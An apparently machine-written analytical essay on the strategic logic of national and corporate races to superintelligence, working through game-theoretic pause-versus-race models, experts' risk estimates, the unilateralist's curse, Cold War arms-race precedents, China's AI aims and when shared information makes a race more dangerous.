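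A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. But racing is faster, and against a rival that pauses it is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in things like computing power and research. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

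where e is about 2.718 and σ is technical uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ really measures how easily luck can overturn a lead.

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. According to the appendix, a state should pause if its rival pauses, provided that

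C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)) − 1.

It should pause even if its rival races, provided that

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(1 − P)(e^B − 1) − 1.

Take two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a prize worth 1, so pausing together is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing alone is therefore better than pausing together as long as C is below 1.59. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is much higher, at 8.86. The payoffs to one state at three different costs are:

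| | Both pause | Races alone | Both race | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| C = 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is 5, they are in an assurance game, where each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Trust. When C is 10, each does better to pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

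In the remaining outcome, Subversion, only the laggard races. This requires a large gap between the two states. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. It would still win 67% of the time if it paused while the laggard raced, so it has less need to race. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it races. With these odds, both states race if C is below 0.97, only the laggard races if C is between 0.97 and 3.66, and both pause if C is higher.

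Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to race is greatest when the states are evenly matched, but their formulas don't quite support this when W is 1 and σ is 0.1. As a gap opens, the laggard has more to gain by overtaking, so the range of costs at which both states race widens at first. Its upper limit rises from 1.59 for equal states to about 3.10 when the frontrunner's chance of winning is 79%. Beyond that point the range shrinks, because the frontrunner becomes willing to pause alone.

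A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Pausing also becomes more attractive when luck matters more, because a racer can be less sure that its extra speed will win. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16.

The model is generous to pausing in one respect, because it treats a pause as removing all the danger while one of the states still wins the prize. If a winner that had paused still had a 5% chance of losing control, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.59 to 2.69. If a moratorium meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, neither state would get the prize, and the moratorium's value would depend on how much they liked the world as it is.

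### What a better estimate would change

Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perceived danger is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Twenty-eight countries then raised concerns about catastrophic risks in the Bletchley Declaration, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

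This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but weaker evidence that states are close to pausing. A government can set up a safety institute and still think defeat by a rival would be nearly as bad as losing control. The White House's talk of "global dominance" in 2025 came after all of these events. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and has campaigned since October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not fully independent. Anyone can check the algebra, but these are reasons to be cautious about the claim that a moratorium may be closer than people think.

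The 15% figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on surveys in which the median researcher gave about a 5% chance of extinction, and partly on an older survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. None of these figures is an estimate of the danger from racing in particular.

Putting a higher danger into the model has an odd effect. At 25% instead of 15%, the thresholds for equal states go from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.84 and 15.8. States become readier to pause together but much less ready to pause alone. This is because the model uses one number for both danger and speed, so a state that takes more risk also gets ahead faster. A state that has simply underestimated the danger is in a different position. It learns that racing at the same speed is more dangerous than it thought. If the speed advantage stays at 0.15 and only the estimate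 of the danger changes, the thresholds are:

| Estimated danger from racing | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C ≥ 6.77 | C ≥ 32.1 |
| 10% | C ≥ 2.88 | C ≥ 14.7 |
| 15% | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 |
| 25% | C ≥ 0.55 | C ≥ 4.22 |

A state that puts C at 5 races whatever its rival does if it thinks the danger is 5%, pauses if its rival will too at 10% or 15%, and pauses alone at 25%. A state that puts C at 0.5, because it fears defeat almost as much as catastrophe, races at every estimate in the table. So accurate information could end a race between states that fear catastrophe much more than defeat and have underestimated the danger. It could also speed up a race if the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared.

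### What company heads and researchers say

Several people who run AI companies have given high estimates of the danger, which is not what we would expect if racers were underrating it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% on 17 September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at around 20%, and International Business Times UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) reported in July 2026 that he accepted this risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

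Some of their employees agree. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, disagrees. He thinks any figure is a wild guess, but he considers such a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

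These people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger means extinction, whereas things could go "really, really badly" in many other ways. Amodei has since stopped giving a single figure. In a September 2026 CNN interview, reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said the chance of disaster was very low if the industry took the right path and could be higher than 10% if it took the wrong one. This is more useful for deciding whether to race, because a developer needs to know how much racing adds to the danger, which an overall figure doesn't show.

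Company heads also have reasons to distort what they say, so their public estimates of the danger could be too high or too low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts that many people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing because it came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

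*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* allows a comparison with people who don't run companies. It presents the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts carried out the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. One question asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

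*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median therefore doubled in about a year, while the mean rose only slightly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and say that most groups responded at similar rates.

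The 2024 survey had more obvious limits. Only about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. Results also depend on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the typical answer beforehand was around 50%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

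A high estimate of the danger also doesn't make it someone's main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds, to ask 272 experts for their three greatest concerns up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 27% chose them, and 22% chose dangerous capabilities. Researchers also disagree about speed. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it was at the time, and 34% if it developed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

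Nobody can check whether these estimates are accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". But Amodei and Musk, both company heads, seem no less worried than other experts, since their figures are at least twice the median researcher's.

People at the leading companies may even be more worried on some points. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

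### Why someone might see the danger and race anyway

Some leaders who name a large risk and race anyway may have concluded that the benefits are worth it. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei said this taught him how urgent such problems are. Someone who thinks AI will save millions of lives can accept a considerable risk without misjudging anything. A company head may also count only the company's share of a loss that would fall on everyone, as in the earlier example of private gain and shared loss.

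They may also think their own company is safer than its rivals. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic's founders felt they "really needed to do a good job of building" the technology. He told CNN that if his side goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge". Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI. According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. The judge told the lawyers that Musk was now building another AI company "despite these risks".

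Suppose a developer believes that it would lose control of superintelligence 10% of the time, and that its rivals would do so 20% of the time. If it stays out of the race, a rival will win and the danger is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the danger falls to 15%. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry and adds 6 percentage points to each developer's risk, the danger rises to 21%, so staying out would have been safer.

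A developer can therefore be right about the overall danger and still be wrong to race, because it has misjudged its own safety or its effect on others. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four have misjudged their own safety. Misjudged effects on others are harder to detect, but the industry's history gives some reason to suspect them. Musk and others founded OpenAI to counter Google, people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI, so each attempt to do better also added a competitor.

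Discounting is the explanation closest to Hampton's. A company head with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 counts a loss ten years away at about 35% of its full size, so a C of 10 counts as about 3.5. In the model with equal states, this turns a player who would have paused alone into one who pauses only if the rival does. This explanation requires the prize to come sooner than the loss, because otherwise discounting shrinks the prize at least as much. Revenue and share sales do come sooner, but the benefits of superintelligence itself might arrive at about the same time as the danger.

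Roussel and colleagues mention a related problem for governments that their model leaves out. A ruling party has to win the next election, so it may make short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. The state as a whole would then behave like Hampton's shortsighted man, even if every politician in it judged their own interests correctly.

Motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them, is also plausible, though hard to prove. A founder who decided that nobody should build superintelligence would have to close the company, so it is more comfortable to believe that superintelligence is coming anyway. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". This belief makes it easier to carry on, but it might still be true. Coxon's claim that executives are afraid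 in private suggests that most of them still believe there is a danger. If they have deceived themselves, it is more likely about how safe their own company is or whether anyone could stop.

Coxon explains the two companies' behaviour differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" what is at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understand it but are "locked in a race", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, a better estimate might change minds at a company like OpenAI but not at one like Anthropic. He has worked at both, though this is one person's impression. In a broadcast on TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said Coxon had concluded that no private company can build AI safely because of competition and the race with China. Amodei also calls the situation a trap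 in his essay, because the prize is so dazzling that people find it very hard to accept any restraint, according to Digi24's *Un rit de trecere catastrofal pentru specia umană*.

### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

Error can drive a race even when developers are right about the danger on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts if the action seems good on balance. If the action is harmful, one member who overrates it is enough to cause the harm. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

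Suppose five developers are deciding whether to go ahead with a dangerous AI system. The true value of going ahead, counting everyone's gains and losses, is −1. The developers' estimates are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −2 and 0. A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above 0, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%. So at least one goes ahead 58% of the time, although each developer decides correctly 84% of the time.

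The chance of a mistake grows with the number of developers:

| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

This can happen without greed, bias or impatience. Similarly, when bidders at an auction have to guess what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high.

Unlike the developers in the example, real developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably not independent. If they all made the same error, five developers would be no more dangerous than one, and the chance would fall back to 16%. But their estimates are probably also biased, because people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build are less likely to start a company to build it, and some of those who change their minds resign, as Coxon did. The survey of researchers may therefore be a poor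 guide to the views of the few people whose decisions set the pace. Developers also want the prize for themselves, which makes them more willing to go ahead than people who care only about the common good.

In a race, the cautious members of a group don't just suffer the result, as they do in the unilateralist's curse, but also have a reason to join in. Suppose the two equal states from the earlier model, with C at 5, disagree about the danger from racing. The first thinks it is 5%, so it races whatever the other does. The second thinks it is 15% and would have paused with a willing rival, but it races too, because C would have to be at least 8.86 for it to pause alone. If 15% is correct, only the first state has made a mistake. Similarly, in Hampton's account, people with good judgement fight because others have poor judgement. But the poor judgement here is optimism about a danger, and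 the optimistic state may be very patient.

Better information can help a lot if it reaches everyone. If the standard deviation of the five estimates were 0.5 instead of 1, the chance of at least one developer going ahead would fall from 58% to 11%. If the developers shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance would be about 1%. But giving accurate information only to the four most cautious developers would achieve nothing, because they were going to hold back anyway.

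Bostrom and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the problem without settling who is right. A developer could ask what it would think if it knew that everyone else had decided not to go ahead, and require a higher estimate before acting. In one of their examples, four people should each act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. With a true value of −1, that would cut the chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%, though it would also stop some good projects. If the five developers instead accepted a majority vote, they would go ahead only 3% of the time.

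In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines for continuing. But they did not think that whoever finished first might dominate the rest. National laws would not be enough for AI either. Bostrom and colleagues note that when each country makes its own rules, the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

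One objection is that progress has often depended on people who went ahead when almost everyone else thought they were wrong. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, partly because people used to defer too much to authority, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The argument from past progress is weaker still for superintelligence, because a society can learn from a failed experiment only if it survives.

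One of their own examples comes from the beginning of an arms race. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful bomb. He told no one at first because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on such a weapon and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He understood the danger of the bomb from the start, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

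## Do racers misread their rivals, and does better information help?

Rotblat had good reason to fear Germany but was wrong about it, and the work he helped start continued after the fear had gone. A race to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s also grew out of overestimating the other side and outlasted that overestimate. Both cases matter for AI because American advocates of racing cite China as the reason, and several researchers think these advocates have misjudged China's aims.

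### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. Germany soon controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, and it still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. Scientists who had fled to Britain and the United States assumed that he and his colleagues were well ahead in developing an atomic bomb.

The German army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. It handed the research over to civilian scientists, who mostly tried to build a reactor and never got one to sustain a chain reaction. Later that year, the United States set up the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb. The project's cost had reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

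In November 1944, an American intelligence team searched a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project within weeks, but hardly anyone followed him. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. After the surrender, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at a country house. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, show that some of them at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

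By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent about $2 billion on a weapon that was nearly ready. Some officials also had the Soviet Union in mind. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 warning that atomic bombs might be possible. In 1947 he told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Accurate information about the German program might therefore have delayed the start of the American project, but when it came in 1944 it changed the mind of one physicist.

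### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would believe they were too far behind to compete and would give in to Soviet demands. Instead, the Americans hurried to catch up. The US Air Force was privately predicting hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

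American spy satellites began sending back photographs in August 1960. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers from 50–100 to 10–25, according to a declassified document. The Soviet Union actually had only 4 missiles in place, compared with 40 for the United States.

The United States kept building missiles despite the satellite evidence. It already had ten times as many as the Soviet Union, yet Emery-Xu and colleagues put its force at over 1,000 by 1965, a twenty-five-fold increase. The evidence may have helped the government refuse the Air Force's request for still more.

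Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained why in a speech in September 1967. In 1961, he said, the Soviet Union had very few missiles but enough industry to build many. The Americans had no evidence that it planned to, but they prepared for the possibility. He thought that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. The satellites had shown how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not how many it planned to build.

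In 1960 the Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles was imaginary. By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more of them than the United States, partly because of the American build-up.

In both races, the error was corrected only after it had had most of its effect. By then, the people running the Manhattan Project had found new reasons to continue, and the missile builders had replaced a false belief about the present with a worry about the future that no photograph could remove. Neither case shows that information is useless. In both, the people who regretted the race thought better information would have made a difference if it had come earlier or had been about plans.

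### What China seems to want

In those cases, the Americans misjudged how much progress a rival had made, whereas the dispute about China is mainly about its goals.

The most complete statement of Chinese AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). Its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it does not commit to any particular approach. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and countries gained from those by using them widely rather than by having them first. The government has also made no concerted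 effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, and independent researcher Kristy Loke reached the same view in their 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They report that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is close and think current methods are a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority.

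The main evidence on the other side comes from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In the autumn of 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited this as a reason not to pause, arguing that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

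Wu's announcement is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence, or wants investors to think it does, but weaker evidence of a national race. Alibaba sells cloud computing and could use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers. Other Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

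The two readings are partly about different people. The Chinese government seems mainly to want wide use of AI, while some Chinese companies want superintelligence. The United States is similarly divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues add that a government bent on racing to superintelligence would hardly have let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. A Chinese official who assumed that the US government shared OpenAI's ambitions could be making the same mistake as an American who treats Alibaba's roadmap as Chinese government policy.

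It is harder to tell how long China's present aims will last. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to bet everything on computing power. If so, part of China's restraint comes from these shortages, and that part might end if China gets more chips. The advisers' doubts about AGI could also fade, because AI systems have improved a great deal since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described those doubts in 2025.

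Putting AI into wide use also takes much the same resources as racing to build superintelligence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes China as competing mainly by putting AI to work. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, trains about half of the world's AI researchers, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Building superintelligence would require researchers and electricity, though robots would be of little use.

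Public plans can mislead too. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities that it left off most maps. A government with a secret project to build superintelligence would publish innocent-looking plans, but it would struggle to hide its data centres.

### Is the race a fiction?

In a chapter called *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

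There is plenty of evidence that companies have found the story useful. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

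A company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one, so none of this shows that the story is false. Calling it a fiction requires evidence about what China is doing, and the sources on that are less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues rely on for much of what they say about who promotes the race. Rendall and colleagues conclude more cautiously that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as though it were.

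The most serious reply is that China may start racing later. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would at some point recognize the importance of AGI and then make an enormous effort to build it. Evidence that it hasn't done so yet doesn't refute him. An American official could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China today and still want as large a lead as possible before China makes that effort, much as McNamara prepared for missiles that nobody had yet decided to build.

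But the preparation may itself prompt China to race. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

Articles for the Lowy Institute and Lawfare object that the word "race" implies a finish line. This objection fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive lead.

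The American and Chinese governments now have a way to ask each other directly about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The United States says both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", so the difference in names may not mean much, but it fits the view that superintelligence is more of an American preoccupation. Also on 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The next exchange is due by November. These talks might help the two sides understand each other, but so far they have not agreed to slow down.

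### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Whether talking makes the race safer depends on what the two sides tell each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which learning about a rival's capability can make a disaster more likely.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that hits everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus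 its *enmity*, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, which adds at most 0.005 to its expected value. But the cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore never leaves a team better off, so both take complete precautions and there is no danger.

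Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability. In the model's solution, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A weak team suspects that it is behind and takes more risk, while a strong team expects to win and can be more careful.

If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its level of safety based on the size of its lead. Say the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. The leader sets its safety at 0.1, which gives it a score of 1.7. Its rival could match that only by taking no precautions, and then a win would mean certain disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of a safe win. The leader therefore accepts a 90% chance of disaster, but would have accepted only 10% without knowing how close its rival was.

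For other pairs of teams, the same knowledge makes things safer:

| Capabilities | Danger if each knows only its own | Danger if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 50% | 20% |

A team can race less hard if it learns that it is far ahead, but not if its lead is small. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the danger is 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

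Armstrong and colleagues sum up their result by saying that the more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger. Their own formulas give a more mixed picture:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
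| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but developers are no longer completely ignorant. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could say that developers effectively didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies that build and test a new model every few months know much more, so their choice is between the last two columns. Openness is the safer of the two in the third row, because enmity there is fairly low and cutting corners makes a large difference to who wins.

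The first two rows also suggest that secrecy is not the main concern. Halving the enmity when capabilities are public cuts the danger from 42% to 23%, while keeping capabilities private cuts it only to 33%. Going from two teams to five raises the danger by much more than either kind of information does.

### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let luck overturn a lead. In their model, the chance of winning follows the same formula that Roussel and colleagues use, except that the lead in score is multiplied by m instead of divided by σ. This m, the *decisiveness* of the race, measures how much a small lead matters. A side that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in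 which m is infinite.

The effect is easiest to see when two rivals know they are exactly equal and their enmity is 1. Each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises that chance by mx/4. A win is worth s, the level of safety, so the gain is smx/4. The loss is x/2, as before, so the gain equals the loss when s is 2/m. If m is 2 or less, both sides take complete precautions. If m is 4, they accept a 50% chance of disaster, and if it is 20, a 90% chance. So learning that they are equal is dangerous for equal rivals only if a slight edge would probably decide the race.

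Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In the example they use most, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, this happens when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer on balance, because rivals who are far apart race less hard and rivals who are close have less to gain from haste. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this finding as a limit on Armstrong and colleagues' result.

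Nobody can measure m for a real race, but it should be high when people know how to turn effort into results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of work would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish, and they began to spend heavily.

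American AI companies mostly believe that more computing power reliably produces better AI, which would make the race decisive. Several leading Chinese scientists disagree. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If he is right, a few months' lead in today's methods may be worth little. But developers act on how decisive they believe the race is, so news that a rival is close behind could affect them more in San Francisco than in Beijing.

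Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with past races. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Americans rushed to launch their own. Their first attempt failed in December, and they succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and provoked no race, although it had built six bombs by 1990.

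Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it, and the missile race only partly fits it. The United States did build faster when it wrongly believed it was behind. But in the model, rivals who discover they are far apart should compete less, and the United States kept building for years after it discovered it was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that their model is about being first with a dangerous new technology, not about building more of the weapons that already exist. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open which of the two the AI race will resemble once several countries have very advanced systems.

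### Capabilities and intentions

In both models, every team knows from the start what the others want. All teams have the same level of enmity, and only their capabilities are unknown. The models therefore don't show what would happen if a team learned that its rival would rather slow down.

Two sides in an assurance game lack this second sort of knowledge. *Racing to Ruin (2026)* describes a version of the game for companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if, and only if, its rivals do. If the companies cannot observe one another well, they end up in what economists call a war of attrition, in which each harms itself by carrying on while it waits for the others to give up. Better information would help here if it showed whether rivals had really stopped.

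If American inspectors visited a Chinese developer, they might learn that its best model is only three months behind the leading American one and that it has stopped training anything larger. The first fact would be a reason for the American government to hurry if the race is decisive, while the second would be a reason to slow down, at least if that government would prefer both sides to stop. An inspection that revealed only the second fact would be better for both countries. Inspectors might, for example, check how many chips are running and for how long, without testing the models, although a chip count also reveals something about capability. The new incident channel between the two governments could raise a similar problem, because a report that an AI system has escaped its controls also reveals how capable the system is.

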